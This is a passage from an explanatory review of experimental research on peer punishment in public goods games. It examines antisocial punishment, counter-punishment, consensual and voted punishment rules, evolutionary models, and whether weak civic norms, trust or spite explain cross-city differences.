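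Punishment raised contributions in both versions. When contributing was pointless, students gave 5.6 units on average with punishment and 1.6 without. When it was harmful, they gave 3.4 with punishment and 0.7 without. Of the students who could punish, 72% did so at least once. As in ordinary public goods games, high contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it.

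In the harmful version, students in groups with punishment earned 10.8 units less over the 20 rounds. That is exactly the loss from their extra contributions (a fifth of 2.7 units a round), so the figure seems to leave out the cost of the punishment itself. These groups handed out an average of 39 punishment points in the first 19 rounds, although the typical group handed out only about 12. Each point destroys four units, one from the sender and three from the receiver, so punishment cost each member another 39 units on average, more than the extra contributions did.

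High contributors might have punished out of self-interest, to extort contributions from others, since they gain 0.2 units from each unit that someone else contributes. The students mostly said they punished for fairness or to raise contributions, but people may describe their own motives flatteringly, and someone acting from self-interest would also want to raise contributions. Abbink and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 115 people read the instructions for the harmful game, with or without punishment, and rated how appropriate each possible contribution was. One of their answers counted for payment, and they earned an extra 10 Australian dollars if it matched the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed rather than their own opinion.

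More than half of the raters judged contributing nothing to be very inappropriate. On average, they rated contributions below five units as inappropriate and contributions above five as appropriate, whether or not the instructions mentioned punishment. So the raters shared the view that people ought to contribute, even in a game where contributing made the group poorer.

The sixteen-city experiment lacks this kind of evidence. Students without punishment gave 0.7 units out of 20, while people who only read the rules of the same game condemned giving nothing. The students gave far less than these raters approved of, and punishment moved their giving closer to what the raters approved of. Without punishment, the students in the earlier Melbourne sessions may also have contributed less than people approved of. This inference is indirect, because the raters did not play the game themselves, and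 the earlier students played a different game, in which contributing helped the group.

The raters' answers also suggest that punishment can affect the norm it enforces. Before rating the last round, some raters saw the first 19 rounds played by a real group. Those who saw a group without punishment, in which contributions had usually collapsed, were more tolerant of giving nothing than those who had read only the instructions. Among the 30 who saw a group with punishment, those who saw more punishment tended to judge giving nothing more harshly (a rank correlation of −0.67). They may have been reacting to other differences between the groups, such as how much the members contributed. But if watching punishment does strengthen disapproval, enforcement partly creates the norm, and the amplifier view is too simple in treating the norm as something people bring with them.

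The results fall well short of showing that punishment can sustain "anything else". Punishment raised contributions to the harmful project to 3.4 units out of 20, whereas Melbourne students who played the ordinary game with punishment contributed 14.1. The two experiments differ in length and other details, but punishment cost the same in both. People may be less willing to enforce a norm that makes everyone poorer, or their targets may be less willing to give in. The norm was also not arbitrary. Abbink and colleagues think it came from ordinary ideas of fairness and generosity, and they compare it to exchanging Christmas presents, which is generous but inefficient. The students applied a generally useful rule where it did harm, so the experiment does not show a group enforcing a rule that its members found strange.

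Perhaps people don't punish to uphold norms at all. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow et al., 2012) compared the theory that punishment evolved to maintain cooperative group norms with the theory that it evolved to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Wherever the two theories' predictions differed, participants behaved as the personal-gain theory predicted. This challenges the amplifier view's explanation of punishment more than its predictions. Someone who punishes to get better treatment may still use shared norms to decide what treatment to demand, and will get it more easily when the target accepts those norms.

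### Substitutes or complements?

An older literature, including the work of Ostrom, Walker and Gardner on shared resources, holds that informal sanctions among neighbors and trading partners often substitute for formal law where courts are absent, corrupt or far away. Hwang and Bowles (2012) similarly write that the prospect of punishment may sustain cooperation in groups whose formal constraints and incentives are insufficient.

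Herrmann and colleagues conclude the opposite, that informal sanctions and formal law are complements and each works better when the other is strong. In countries with a strong rule of law, people trust the police and the courts and disapprove of private revenge. They therefore punish contributors less, and their punishment of free riders has more effect. In countries with a weak rule of law, people are used to taking revenge themselves, and they do so in the game as well. On this view, informal enforcement works worst where it is most needed. Herrmann and colleagues add that the damage done by antisocial punishment is another reason for modern societies to leave punishment to the state.

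The regression results provide no evidence that people make up for weak courts by policing each other. Students from countries with a weak rule of law did not punish free riders more heavily; the estimated relationship is close to zero and, if anything, they punished slightly less. The results also support only part of the case that the rule of law and peer punishment are complements, because a strong rule of law is associated with less misuse of punishment but not with more willingness to punish free riders.

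The two sides may also be describing different situations. "Substitute" can mean that people turn to informal sanctions when the law fails them, or that these sanctions then work as well as the law would have. Successful communities show that informal sanctions can work that well, but researchers who study such communities will see fewer of the cases where informal enforcement collapsed into feuding. The sixteen-city experiment avoids this selection bias because it includes the failures. However, farmers who share an irrigation canal know one another, can discuss what each owes, and can usually find out who imposed a penalty and why. The students in Athens and Muscat faced three strangers on a computer network, could not talk to them, and never learned who had punished them.

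## The view that the rules of enforcement decide

On the third view, contributors in Athens and Muscat suffered because the rules let anyone punish anonymously, for any reason and without anybody else's agreement. A group could therefore protect contributors with the same members by changing who may punish whom and under what conditions. If this is right, people with cooperative norms should fail to sustain cooperation under bad enforcement rules, and people from places with much antisocial punishment should sustain it under good ones.

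### When targets can strike back

Anonymity exposes contributors to attack, but it also protects people who punish free riders. The review *Punishment* notes that most studies in which punishment raises cooperation prevent the targets from retaliating, for example by reshuffling groups every round. Once players learn who punished them, they can punish that player in return, which is called counter-punishment.

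Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, tested the effect of counter-punishment on students at Royal Holloway, University of London. He followed the Zurich design but added a third stage, in which players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them and could take money only from those who had punished them. In three sessions with 36 students, the groups changed every round. Another 12 students played the ordinary version for comparison. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

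| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets cannot strike back | 6.9 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Targets can strike back | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

(The 5.0 is the average of the three sessions. The paper itself gives 3.8, which does not match its session figures.)

Over all ten rounds, contributions rose by a similar proportion in both versions, so this small experiment is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. The difference was clearer in the last round, when students who faced retaliation gave a third of what the others gave. They had also become reluctant to punish, using only 136 of 1,080 opportunities, and targets struck back in a quarter of those cases. The published study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that cooperation broke down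 because contributors were less willing to punish free riders, and that groups earned less than they did without any punishment.

*Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated revenge from a more useful kind of second punishment, aimed at members who let a free rider off. The experiment assigned 120 students in Rennes, France, to five versions of the game, with six fixed groups of four in each. One version had a single punishment stage. Three others had two stages and differed in what players learned in between. In the first of these, players learned only who had punished them, so they could take revenge. In the second, they learned only how the other members had punished one another, so they could punish leniency towards free riders. In the third, they learned both.

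Players took revenge, which lowered contributions. They also punished members who had failed to punish, as the moralists in Boyd and Richerson's model do, but this raised contributions by less than revenge lowered them. In the fifth version, which had five punishment stages with everything visible, contributions were significantly lower than with one stage, and groups earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Both groups of students came from the same university, so the difference in rules, rather than in norms, explains the result.

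A second stage of punishment can also help, depending on what players see. In an earlier experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, which Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe, players learned whether each member had punished high or low contributors, but not which individuals. This prevented revenge but still let players punish those who had punished high contributors, whom they punished the most. Contributions and earnings rose.

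Retaliation may also explain some of the antisocial punishment in ordinary games. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) gave players many possible punishment stages and found no antisocial punishment in the first one. They infer that such punishment is usually "pre-emptive retaliation". In a game with a single stage, a free rider who expects to be punished by high contributors can retaliate only by punishing them at the same time. If so, the students in Athens may have been retaliating against punishers they could not identify, rather than objecting to generosity. But students in Boston also had only one stage and rarely punished high contributors, so the single-stage rule cannot be the whole explanation.

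Players in *counter-punishment* experiments usually cannot communicate, but in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* members of fixed groups could do so before contributing, before punishing, or both. They contributed and earned more whenever they could communicate, whether or not the targets of punishment could punish back. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, note that earlier evidence had suggested peer punishment can repay its costs under two conditions: a long time horizon and no opportunity for revenge. Communication may make the second condition less important.

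### Voting on whom to punish

A group harmed by an unrestricted power to punish might agree to restrict it. In *Who to Punish?*, Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2009) let groups do so by majority vote. Members voted separately on whether to allow punishment of people who contributed less than the group average and of people who contributed more.

No group voted to allow punishment of above-average contributors. Most groups eventually allowed punishment of below-average contributors, and these groups had high contributions and high earnings. Any member who still wanted to punish an above-average contributor could not, so the vote removed antisocial punishment without changing anyone's character, as expected under the third view.

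### Requiring a second punisher

Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, tested a restriction that does not need a vote. At the University of Siena, Italy, 240 students played in groups of five that changed every round. The endowment and the return per token were the same as in the sixteen cities. The students played ten rounds without punishment, then ten with it. In the ordinary version, anyone could punish alone. In the "consensual" version, punishment took effect only if at least two members targeted the same person. If only one member did, the request cost that member nothing and the target was not told about it.

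Students gave an average of 8.5 tokens under the consensual rule and 4.5 under the ordinary one. Contributions under the consensual rule rose from 6.9 to 9.8 over the ten rounds. In the last round, students under that rule earned 13% more than students had in the last round without punishment, while those under the ordinary rule earned 20% less.

The consensual groups achieved this with the least punishment. The rule blocked more than 70% of attempts to punish people who had given over 15 tokens, but less than 10% of attempts to punish those who had given nothing. Nobody had told the students whom to punish. The difference arose because students who wanted to punish contributors found fewer allies than those who wanted to punish free riders.

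The consensual rule raised contributions a good deal in Siena, but two of the four sessions account for the increase. The average of 8.5 tokens was also modest compared with the 11.5 that students in Zurich gave under the ordinary rule, where groups also changed every round.

A third version of the Siena experiment suggests why a group may need such a rule. Students punished in sequence and could see how much punishment each target had already received, but they did not adjust their own punishment to it. Contributions were no higher than in the ordinary version. Casari and Luini infer that people value the act of punishing more than the combined effect of everyone's punishment on the free rider. If so, they are unlikely to coordinate their punishment unless the rules require it.

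Coordination can also help punishers spread when they are rare. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, a model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010), punishers first signal that they are ready to punish and act only if enough others have signalled too. The burden on each punisher also falls as more take part. Punishers can spread from small numbers because a lone punisher, unlike the lone moralist in the earlier example, loses only the effort of signalling.

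### When the lowest contribution counts

Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, kept the punishment rules the same and changed what contributions produce. They ran the experiment in Valencia because earlier experiments had found weak effects of punishment in Spain and much antisocial punishment elsewhere in Southern Europe. The 116 students played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds without punishment, then 20 with it. Each student received 50 tokens per round. Punishment was anonymous and had the usual price.

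The instructions for the two games differed by one line. In the standard game, each student earned the tokens they kept plus twice the group's *average* contribution. In the other, which economists call a weakest-link game, each student earned the tokens they kept plus twice the group's *lowest* contribution. A sea wall works the same way, because it protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch.

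| | Standard game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good without punishment, % of maximum | 41 | 53 |
| Public good with punishment, % of maximum | 60 | 83 |
| Share of chances used to punish someone who gave less | 48% | 34% |
| Share of chances used to punish someone who gave more | 33% | 8% |
| Gains from cooperation without punishment, % of maximum | 41 | 46 |
| Gains from cooperation with punishment, % of maximum | 18 | 69 |

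Punishment raised contributions in the standard game, but it cost more than the extra cooperation was worth, and 11 of the 15 groups earned less with it. In the weakest-link game, 11 of the 14 groups earned more with punishment, and contributions reached 95% by the end. Students in both games came from the same pool and had the same right to punish, yet antisocial punishment was about four times as frequent in one game as in the other. If it came from a lasting dislike of contributors or a habit of private revenge, it should have been about equally common in both.

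Low contributors have more reason to resist punishment in the standard game than in the weakest-link game. In the standard game, a low contributor gains at the others' expense and loses money by contributing more. In the weakest-link game, nobody gains by giving less than everyone else. If the other three give 50 tokens each, the fourth earns 100 by matching them and 50 by giving nothing. For punishment to work there, low contributors only have to believe that the others will keep their contributions up. Students who gave more than the rest of their group largely kept their contributions up in the next round, although every token above the lowest contribution was wasted.

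Fatas and Mateu reject the explanation that the weakest-link game is easier, because groups without punishment did about equally well in both games. Their argument is only partly convincing, since a game can be hard to coordinate and still give people little reason to punish those who try to coordinate it. The experiment is strong evidence that antisocial punishment depends on the situation, but weaker evidence for any particular enforcement rule. A city can change who punishes tax evasion, but it cannot make its revenue depend on the smallest payment.

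### Antisocial punishment in evolutionary models

Evolutionary models show what happens when successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones disappear. Many use an optional public goods game. As *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* explains, players may sit out for a fixed payoff, which is higher than the payoff in a group of free riders but lower than in a cooperative group. Modellers call players who sit out loners. Earlier models let players punish only free riders, and under that rule punishment could support cooperation.

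David Rand and Martin Nowak (2011) allowed every kind of punishment, including punishment of contributors. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports that punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and that selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions. Most of the antisocial punishers were loners, according to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025). They stopped cooperators from taking over the population by punishing contributors.

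This result depends on letting people who take no part in a project punish those who do, a rule that a real group might well reject. It also has little bearing on Athens, where nobody could sit out. Mainly, it shows that punishment looked effective in earlier models partly because they left out the harmful kind.

The same omission affects models in which players pay into a punishment fund before anyone has broken a rule. A prepaid fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish, but it shows who has refused to pay. Fining those people too addresses the second-order dilemma. In a model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010), such funds could replace peer punishment if they also fined people who contributed to the public good but not to the fund. Most participants in an experiment by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012) chose a fund over peer punishment under the same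 condition.

In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) asked what happens when players can also set up a fund to fine contributors. In their model, groups have five members. Each contributor gives up 1 unit, which is tripled and shared among the other four members. Supporting a fund costs 0.7 units, and each supporter adds 1.5 units to the fine. Loners neither punish nor get punished.

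If players cannot see which funds exist before they decide whether to contribute, the population cycles between contributing, free riding and sitting out. Allowing funds against contributors then lowers cooperation by about 6 percentage points. If players can see the funds, cooperation survives, because some players contribute only when a fund against free riders exists. These opportunists earn 2 in a group that has such a fund and nothing in a group that does not. Supporters of the fund always earn 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If *x* is the share of opportunists in the population, an opportunist has no supporter among the other four members with probability *x*⁴. The two kinds of player therefore do equally well when

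*2 × (1 − x⁴) = 1.3,*

which gives an *x* of about 0.77. Fewer than a quarter of the players support the fund, yet about 73% of groups have one. A supporter among four opportunists earns 1.3 where everyone would otherwise earn nothing, so even a lone supporter profits. Players who fund fines on contributors cannot gain a foothold in this population, because they save 1 unit by not contributing and lose at least 1.5 in fines.

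When people can see the fund, cooperation therefore depends much less on a public-spirited majority. But the fund has to exist, everyone has to see it, and it has to collect its fines.

Two models from 2026 show how much depends on what the modellers allow. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, divide a population into two subgroups whose cooperators punish only free riders from the other one. Cooperation is stable when the two sides punish equally, but weakens when they do not, because free riders exploit the less protected side. For comparison, they also analyse an undivided population in which every cooperator punishes every free rider. Where punishment is strong enough to make full cooperation stable, that population reaches it only if the initial share of cooperators exceeds

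*x\* = [(N − 1)λ + 1 − r/N] / [(N − 1)(γ + λ)]*

where *N* is the size of the group, *r* is the multiplier on contributions, *λ* is what a cooperator pays to punish one free rider, and *γ* is the fine. In groups of five with a multiplier of 2, a punishment cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.3, the threshold is 62.5%. With a multiplier of 4 and a fine of 0.8, it is about 17%. In this model, punishment amplifies what the population starts with, but the rules determine how much cooperation it has to start with.

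*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside authority that can fine or reward any type of player. Fining free riders is the only punishment policy that works consistently, while fining peer punishers reduces cooperation. This result supports leaving peer punishers alone if they never attack cooperators, as in this model and the one by Feng and colleagues. Neither model is a guide to what an authority should do in a group where peer punishers often attack cooperators.

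### Do better rules need better voters?

Defenders of the norms-first view reply that people adopt a good rule only if they already want it. The voters in the experiment by Ertan and colleagues were students at Brown University, about an hour's drive from Boston, the city with the least antisocial punishment. They may have refused to allow punishment of contributors only because most of them already disapproved of it, and we can't infer from their votes how students in Muscat would vote.

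The rule in Siena also relied on what most people wanted, although it did not need a vote. If each of the four other members independently wants to punish a given person with probability *p*, an attempt fails only when none of the remaining three wants to punish that person too, so the rule blocks a share (1 − *p*)³ of attempts. The figures from Siena imply that a member wanted to punish a given high contributor at most about 11% of the time, and a complete free rider more than half the time. In the standard game in Valencia, students used 33% of their chances to punish someone who had given more. At that rate, the rule would block only about 30% of attempts to punish a contributor, and at a rate of 50% it would block one in eight.

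Requiring a second punisher therefore strengthens common demands, good or bad, and suppresses rare ones. It would have done little to protect students who refused to pay into the wasteful project in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, because most people who read the rules of that game condemned giving nothing.

Norms also matter when punished people can retaliate. In an experiment by Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005), anger led them to retaliate and guilt held them back. Allowing retaliation may therefore do more damage in a group whose members see nothing wrong with free riding.

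Still, these replies defend a weaker claim than the one Herrmann and colleagues made. A vote or a two-person rule requires only that the people who want to punish contributors be outnumbered, or at least fail to find allies, not that norms of civic cooperation be strong. That condition may hold in many places where ordinary peer punishment fails. Andrews found that even in Athens, people who contributed more were punished less. The exceptions were Riyadh and Muscat, where a rule that filters out rare demands for punishment would do little to protect contributors. People in places where peer punishment fails do not necessarily reject enforcement, either. When the Erfurt experiment was repeated in Valencia, most participants chose the sanctioning group, although it had no rule to protect contributors.

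Votes on punishment rules in Muscat, Riyadh or Athens would test the third view far better than votes at Brown. Even a favourable result would not show that such votes work in a real community, because laboratory software carries out every vote exactly, while real officials may take bribes.

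## Do weak norms cause antisocial punishment?

Votes and two-person rules protect contributors only where few people want to punish them, so it matters why people want to. Herrmann's team found more antisocial punishment in countries with weaker civic norms, and the norms-first view holds that the weak norms cause it. If that is right, a group has to change what its members approve of before it can safely let them punish each other. But the cause may be something that occurs alongside weak norms, such as distrust, poverty or experience of arbitrary officials. In that case, strengthening the norms might do little to reduce antisocial punishment.

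### Trust as a rival predictor

Balliet and Van Lange combined 83 comparisons of games with and without peer punishment, covering 7,361 participants in 18 countries. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations (a measure of how widely contributions vary). Failed experiments often go unpublished, and when they corrected for those that seemed to be missing, the figure fell to 0.57.

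Punishment raised contributions more in countries where more people told the World Values Survey that most others can be trusted. When Balliet and Van Lange put trust and civic norms into the same analysis, trust was a statistically significant predictor and civic norms narrowly missed significance. The two coefficients were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.24, so this result doesn't show that trust matters more. A rank correlation calculated from the published country averages is slightly higher for civic norms, at about 0.6, than for trust, at about 0.5.

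The table shows seven of the 18 countries. Trust scores in the full set run from 9 to 166.

| Country | Trust | Civic norms | Effect of punishment (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 106 | 9.09 | 1.76 |
| Italy | 70 | 9.03 | 1.60 |
| Israel | 50 | no score | 1.03 |
| South Africa | 34 | 8.41 | 0.22 |
| Saudi Arabia | 107 | 8.32 | −0.15 |
| Turkey | 9 | 9.39 | 0.33 |
| Greece | 52 | 7.00 | −0.16 |

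Each score has one clear exception. Saudis report as much trust as the Dutch, but punishment did not raise contributions in Riyadh. Punishment also had little effect in Istanbul, although Turks condemn cheating more firmly than people in any other country in the analysis.

The meta-analysis also overlaps with the sixteen-city experiment, which supplied all the data for ten of its 18 countries. Only the first four countries in the table had no city in that experiment. Among those four, punishment worked better where trust was higher, and the three with a civic norm score rank in the same order on that score. This gives some support to both scores as predictors, but four countries are very few, and their experiments differed. The South African figure comes from a single-round game, and the Dutch results range from −0.09 to 4.51 standard deviations.

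Differences in study design explained more of the variation in results than trust did. Trust alone explained 11%, and adding the number of rounds, group size and whether groups stayed together raised this to 38%. This fits the view that results depend on the rules of enforcement.

Balliet and Van Lange analysed how much people contributed, not whom they punished. They confirmed that punishment works better in some societies than in others, but they didn't test whether weak norms lead people to punish contributors.

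### Antisocial punishment in Russia

Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann, two of the researchers behind the sixteen-city experiment, looked at this more closely in Russia in *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* (2006). They studied 566 people, most of them from the city of Kursk and nearby villages. They compared young people, who had grown up after the Soviet Union collapsed, with people aged 30 or over, and city residents with villagers. Participants played in groups of three, one round with punishment and one without.

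The older city residents spent 78 tokens punishing people who gave as much as they did or more for every 100 they spent punishing people who gave less. The figure was 39 among young city residents and 23 among the Zurich students in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment. Punishment lowered contributions among the older city residents and made no difference to contributions in the other three groups in the study. It reduced earnings by 29% to 45% across the four groups, compared with 14% in Zurich.

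The Zurich students had played several rounds, so the comparison is not quite fair. *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2008) avoided this problem by running single-round games in both Russia and Switzerland, and still found far more antisocial punishment in Russia. In Balliet and Van Lange's table, punishment raised contributions by about 0.3 standard deviations in the two Swiss samples and lowered them very slightly in the two Russian ones.

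These results fit the sixteen-city correlation, since Russia has one of the weaker civic norm scores. But that score is national, so it cannot explain why older residents of Kursk directed about 44% of their punishment at contributors, compared with 28% among younger residents. Gächter and Herrmann also found that highly educated people and members of voluntary civic organisations were *more* likely to punish contributors. Researchers usually take membership of such organisations as a sign of civic spirit, so if weak civic norms make people punish contributors, one would expect members to be less likely to do so.

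Gächter and Herrmann seem to have become more cautious about motives. In the 2006 version of their paper, they call punishment of contributors "spiteful". The published version, *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (2011), describes only whom people punished.

In *Perceptions of the Appropriate Response to Norm Violation in 57 Societies*, a much larger survey, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2021) asked people how appropriate it was to confront, shun or gossip about someone who had broken a norm. Everywhere, people found these responses more appropriate the worse they thought the behaviour was. But where people approved less of physical confrontation and shunning, they approved more of gossip. So societies can agree that someone has done wrong and still disagree about how others may respond. Players in one city might see an anonymous deduction as a fair reminder, while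 players in another see it as an attack. However, the survey was about responses to bad behaviour, so it isn't direct evidence of why people punish contributors.

### Unpredictable punishment and revenge

Antisocial punishment can also rise without any change in people's norms. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) had 320 people from 41 countries play a public goods game online, in groups of four that changed every round. In the standard version, each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target. In the most unpredictable version, it took a random amount between zero and six, which still averaged three.

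Spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units per round, or from about a fifth of all punishment to a third. Average earnings fell from 10.1 to 5.6 units, below the 10 units each player would have earned if no one in the group had contributed or punished. All the players came from the same international pool, so differences in national norms probably don't explain these changes.

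Salahshour and colleagues suggest that people who receive an unexpectedly large fine feel unfairly treated and take out their anger on others. In all versions of the game, players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on punishing contributors in the next. Because the groups changed, most of the people they punished had not punished them. Their punishment of low contributors rose by about the same amount, so anger seems to make people more punitive in general.

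This may help explain why antisocial punishment is more common in countries with a weak rule of law. Where the police and courts are arbitrary, people may learn to see punishment as bad luck or malice rather than as a response to what they did. They could react angrily to it even if they condemn free riding. In the sixteen-city experiment, though, each punishment point had a fixed effect, so the students would have had to bring this attitude from outside the experiment.

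### Spite and the wish to come out ahead

People also punish when they have nothing to avenge. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) recruited 2,400 people online, nearly all from the United States or India, for a two-player game. One player could take 20 cents from the other, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 cents away from the first. Punishment was antisocial if the first player had taken nothing. Each pair played only once, and the first player could not strike back, so antisocial punishment could not be revenge for earlier punishment or pre-emptive retaliation.

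American players rarely did this. They punished 11% of thefts that left them at least as well off as the thief, and 27% of thefts that left them worse off. Indian players punished 19% and 50% of these thefts, respectively. But when a theft did not leave them worse off than the thief, Indian players punished thieves no more than honest partners. Bone and colleagues found a similar difference when they reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which 16% of Indian players and 3% of American players punished antisocially.

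India's civic norm score was 6.84, lower than that of any country in the sixteen-city experiment, while the American score was 8.73. The result extends the correlation to a new country, with a different game and different researchers. But India and the United States differ in many ways, and Bone and colleagues write that they do not know which of these differences matters. Indian players also punished more in every situation, so their antisocial punishment may reflect a greater readiness to punish anyone. Only 176 Indian players could punish, so the Indian percentages are fairly uncertain.

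Bone and colleagues think that some people punish to raise their own status. Punishing costs the punisher 10 cents and the target 30, so it shifts the difference between them by 20 cents in the punisher's favor. This explains well why players in both countries punished thieves most when the theft had left them with less money than the thief. It explains the punishment of honest partners less well. In three of the four starting positions, the punisher was already richer than a partner who took nothing, and in the fourth they were equal. These punishers may still have wanted to get further ahead.

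If people punish to gain status, they should punish less when it costs them as much as it costs the target. Bone and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which antisocial punishment decreased or disappeared when the costs were equal.

Competition can also change how people use punishment. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* (Paál and Bereczkei, 2015) studied 80 people in a strongly competitive public goods game. Contributions fell steadily even though players could punish, and how much a player contributed had no significant effect on how much others punished them. Players punished one another to rank higher. Students in Athens may have seen the ordinary game as a similar contest, but its rules did not reward finishing ahead of others.

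### Conformity and resentment of generous people

A simple explanation of the sixteen-city results is that people punish anyone who behaves unusually, which would include contributors where most people free-ride. People do punish free riding more when it is rare, which is some evidence for this explanation. But for the explanation to be right, they must also punish cooperation more when cooperation is rare.

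*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In two experiments, 1,039 people played against a series of computer-controlled partners. For some participants, 60% of the partners cooperated, and for the others, 40% did. Participants knew in advance which behaviour was more common. After each round, they could pay to punish their partner.

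In both experiments, participants who defected punished cooperators slightly less when most partners defected. If people punished unusual behaviour, as conformity predicts, they would have punished cooperators more. Participants were also far more likely to punish a defector when most partners cooperated than a cooperator when most partners defected.

One explanation is that defectors resent partners whose cooperation makes them look selfish, and punish them for the embarrassment. Defectors look even worse when nearly everyone else cooperates. In earlier experiments using the same method, participants punished cooperators more when their partners punished them for defecting. But the experiments did not measure embarrassment, so other kinds of annoyance may explain the results equally well.

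This seems to contradict the sixteen-city results, where antisocial punishment was lowest in the most cooperative cities. Both can be true if antisocial punishment arises when some people enforce a norm that others reject. Students in all sixteen cities punished free riders to a similar degree, so free riders everywhere were under pressure to contribute. Perhaps most of those in Boston accepted that they deserved the punishment, while more of those in Muscat did not. If this is right, weak norms do contribute to antisocial punishment, but mainly in groups where some members hold the norm weakly and others hold it strongly. If everyone in a group thought free riding was fine, they would have little reason to punish anyone.

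### Strangers as outsiders

Another possibility is that people reject criticism from strangers in particular. Balliet and Van Lange suggest that in societies with strong family ties and weak norms about cooperating with strangers, people respond to such criticism by retaliating against cooperators. They cite Ermisch and Gambetta (2010), who found that people who spend more time with their families trust strangers less.

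*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* found that people favour their compatriots over foreigners to a similar degree everywhere. Differences in how strongly people favour their own group may therefore explain little of the variation in antisocial punishment between countries. This evidence is weak, though, because the study measured cooperation rather than punishment, and a compatriot can still be a stranger.

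The Russian villages offer more direct evidence against the idea that antisocial punishment comes from hostility to strangers. Older villagers knew 43% of the other participants on average, while older city residents knew 3%, so the villagers were much more likely to be playing with people they knew, even though the games were anonymous. If hostility to strangers were the cause, punishment should have done less damage in the villages, but the older villagers lost 45% of their earnings when punishment was possible, the largest loss of the four groups. Some of that loss came from punishing free riders, so it is only a rough guide to antisocial punishment.

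### Perverse punishment

These explanations all assume that antisocial punishment, as Herrmann's team defined it, is the right thing to explain. Fu and Putterman instead call punishment "perverse" if the target contributed at least the group average and "normal" if the target contributed less, regardless of what the punisher contributed.

The table combines the two classifications. It shows how much each punishment point changed the target's contribution in the next round, in tokens, according to Fu and Putterman's estimates for all sixteen cities.

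| Target's contribution | Punisher gave more than the target | Punisher gave the same or less |
|---|---|---|
| Below the group average | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| At or above the group average | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.37 |

The right-hand column shows antisocial punishment and the bottom row shows perverse punishment. When a free rider punished someone else who gave less than average, the target tended to give more afterwards, though the increase was smaller than when a higher contributor punished them. Some of what Herrmann's team counted as antisocial punishment therefore helped cooperation, while the clear damage came from punishment that was both antisocial and perverse.

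The choice of classification still makes little difference to the comparison between cities, though the original one fits the data slightly better. If all four players contribute nothing, any punishment is both antisocial and perverse, because every target has given as much as the punisher and as much as the average. Neither classification therefore separates players who lash out because nobody is contributing from players who punish generosity. Low contributions also create more opportunities for some kinds of antisocial punishment. In the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, 11.8% of all opportunities to punish involved a below-average contributor who had given at least as much as the punisher, compared with 5.8% in the other eight. Players in the first eight cities also used these opportunities more often, so opportunity explains only part of the difference.

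### Which way does the influence run?

Antisocial punishment lowers cooperation, but low cooperation may also produce antisocial punishment. The rank correlation of −0.90 between the two across the sixteen cities therefore cannot show which causes the other. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* avoided this problem because a computer set the partners' choices, so punishment could not change them. There, more cooperation led to slightly more antisocial punishment. The strong negative correlation across cities may arise mostly because antisocial punishment lowers cooperation.

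This objection applies less to the correlation with civic norms, since an hour in a laboratory cannot change the results of a national survey. But antisocial punishment in everyday life may also weaken a country's norms. Where people who report tax evasion or confront fare dodgers suffer for it, others may stop doing so and gradually come to see cheating as normal. Balliet and Van Lange make a related argument that trust helps people enforce norms, and that successful enforcement in turn gives them reason to trust each other.

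Some third factor could also produce both weak norms and antisocial punishment. In Balliet and Van Lange's data, countries with stronger civic norms tend to be richer (a correlation of 0.55) and to have more competitive economies (0.66). National income predicted the success of punishment until Balliet and Van Lange added a score for democracy, after which income no longer predicted it. This does not show that democracy was the real cause, because 18 countries are too few to separate influences that usually occur together.

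The sixteen-city experiment covered only fifteen countries. In a sample that small, two unrelated scores will have a correlation stronger than 0.51, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Neighbouring countries also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. *Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010) groups the sixteen cities into six world cultures. If each culture counted as a single case, the one-in-twenty threshold would rise to 0.81. The appropriate threshold is somewhere between 0.51 and 0.81, because countries within a culture still differ.

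In the same analysis, cultural background affected cooperation even after accounting for differences between individuals and between groups, especially when players could punish. The differences between cities are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which students took part. But the analysis does not show which part of a culture matters, and civic norms are only one possibility.

### What a causal test would need

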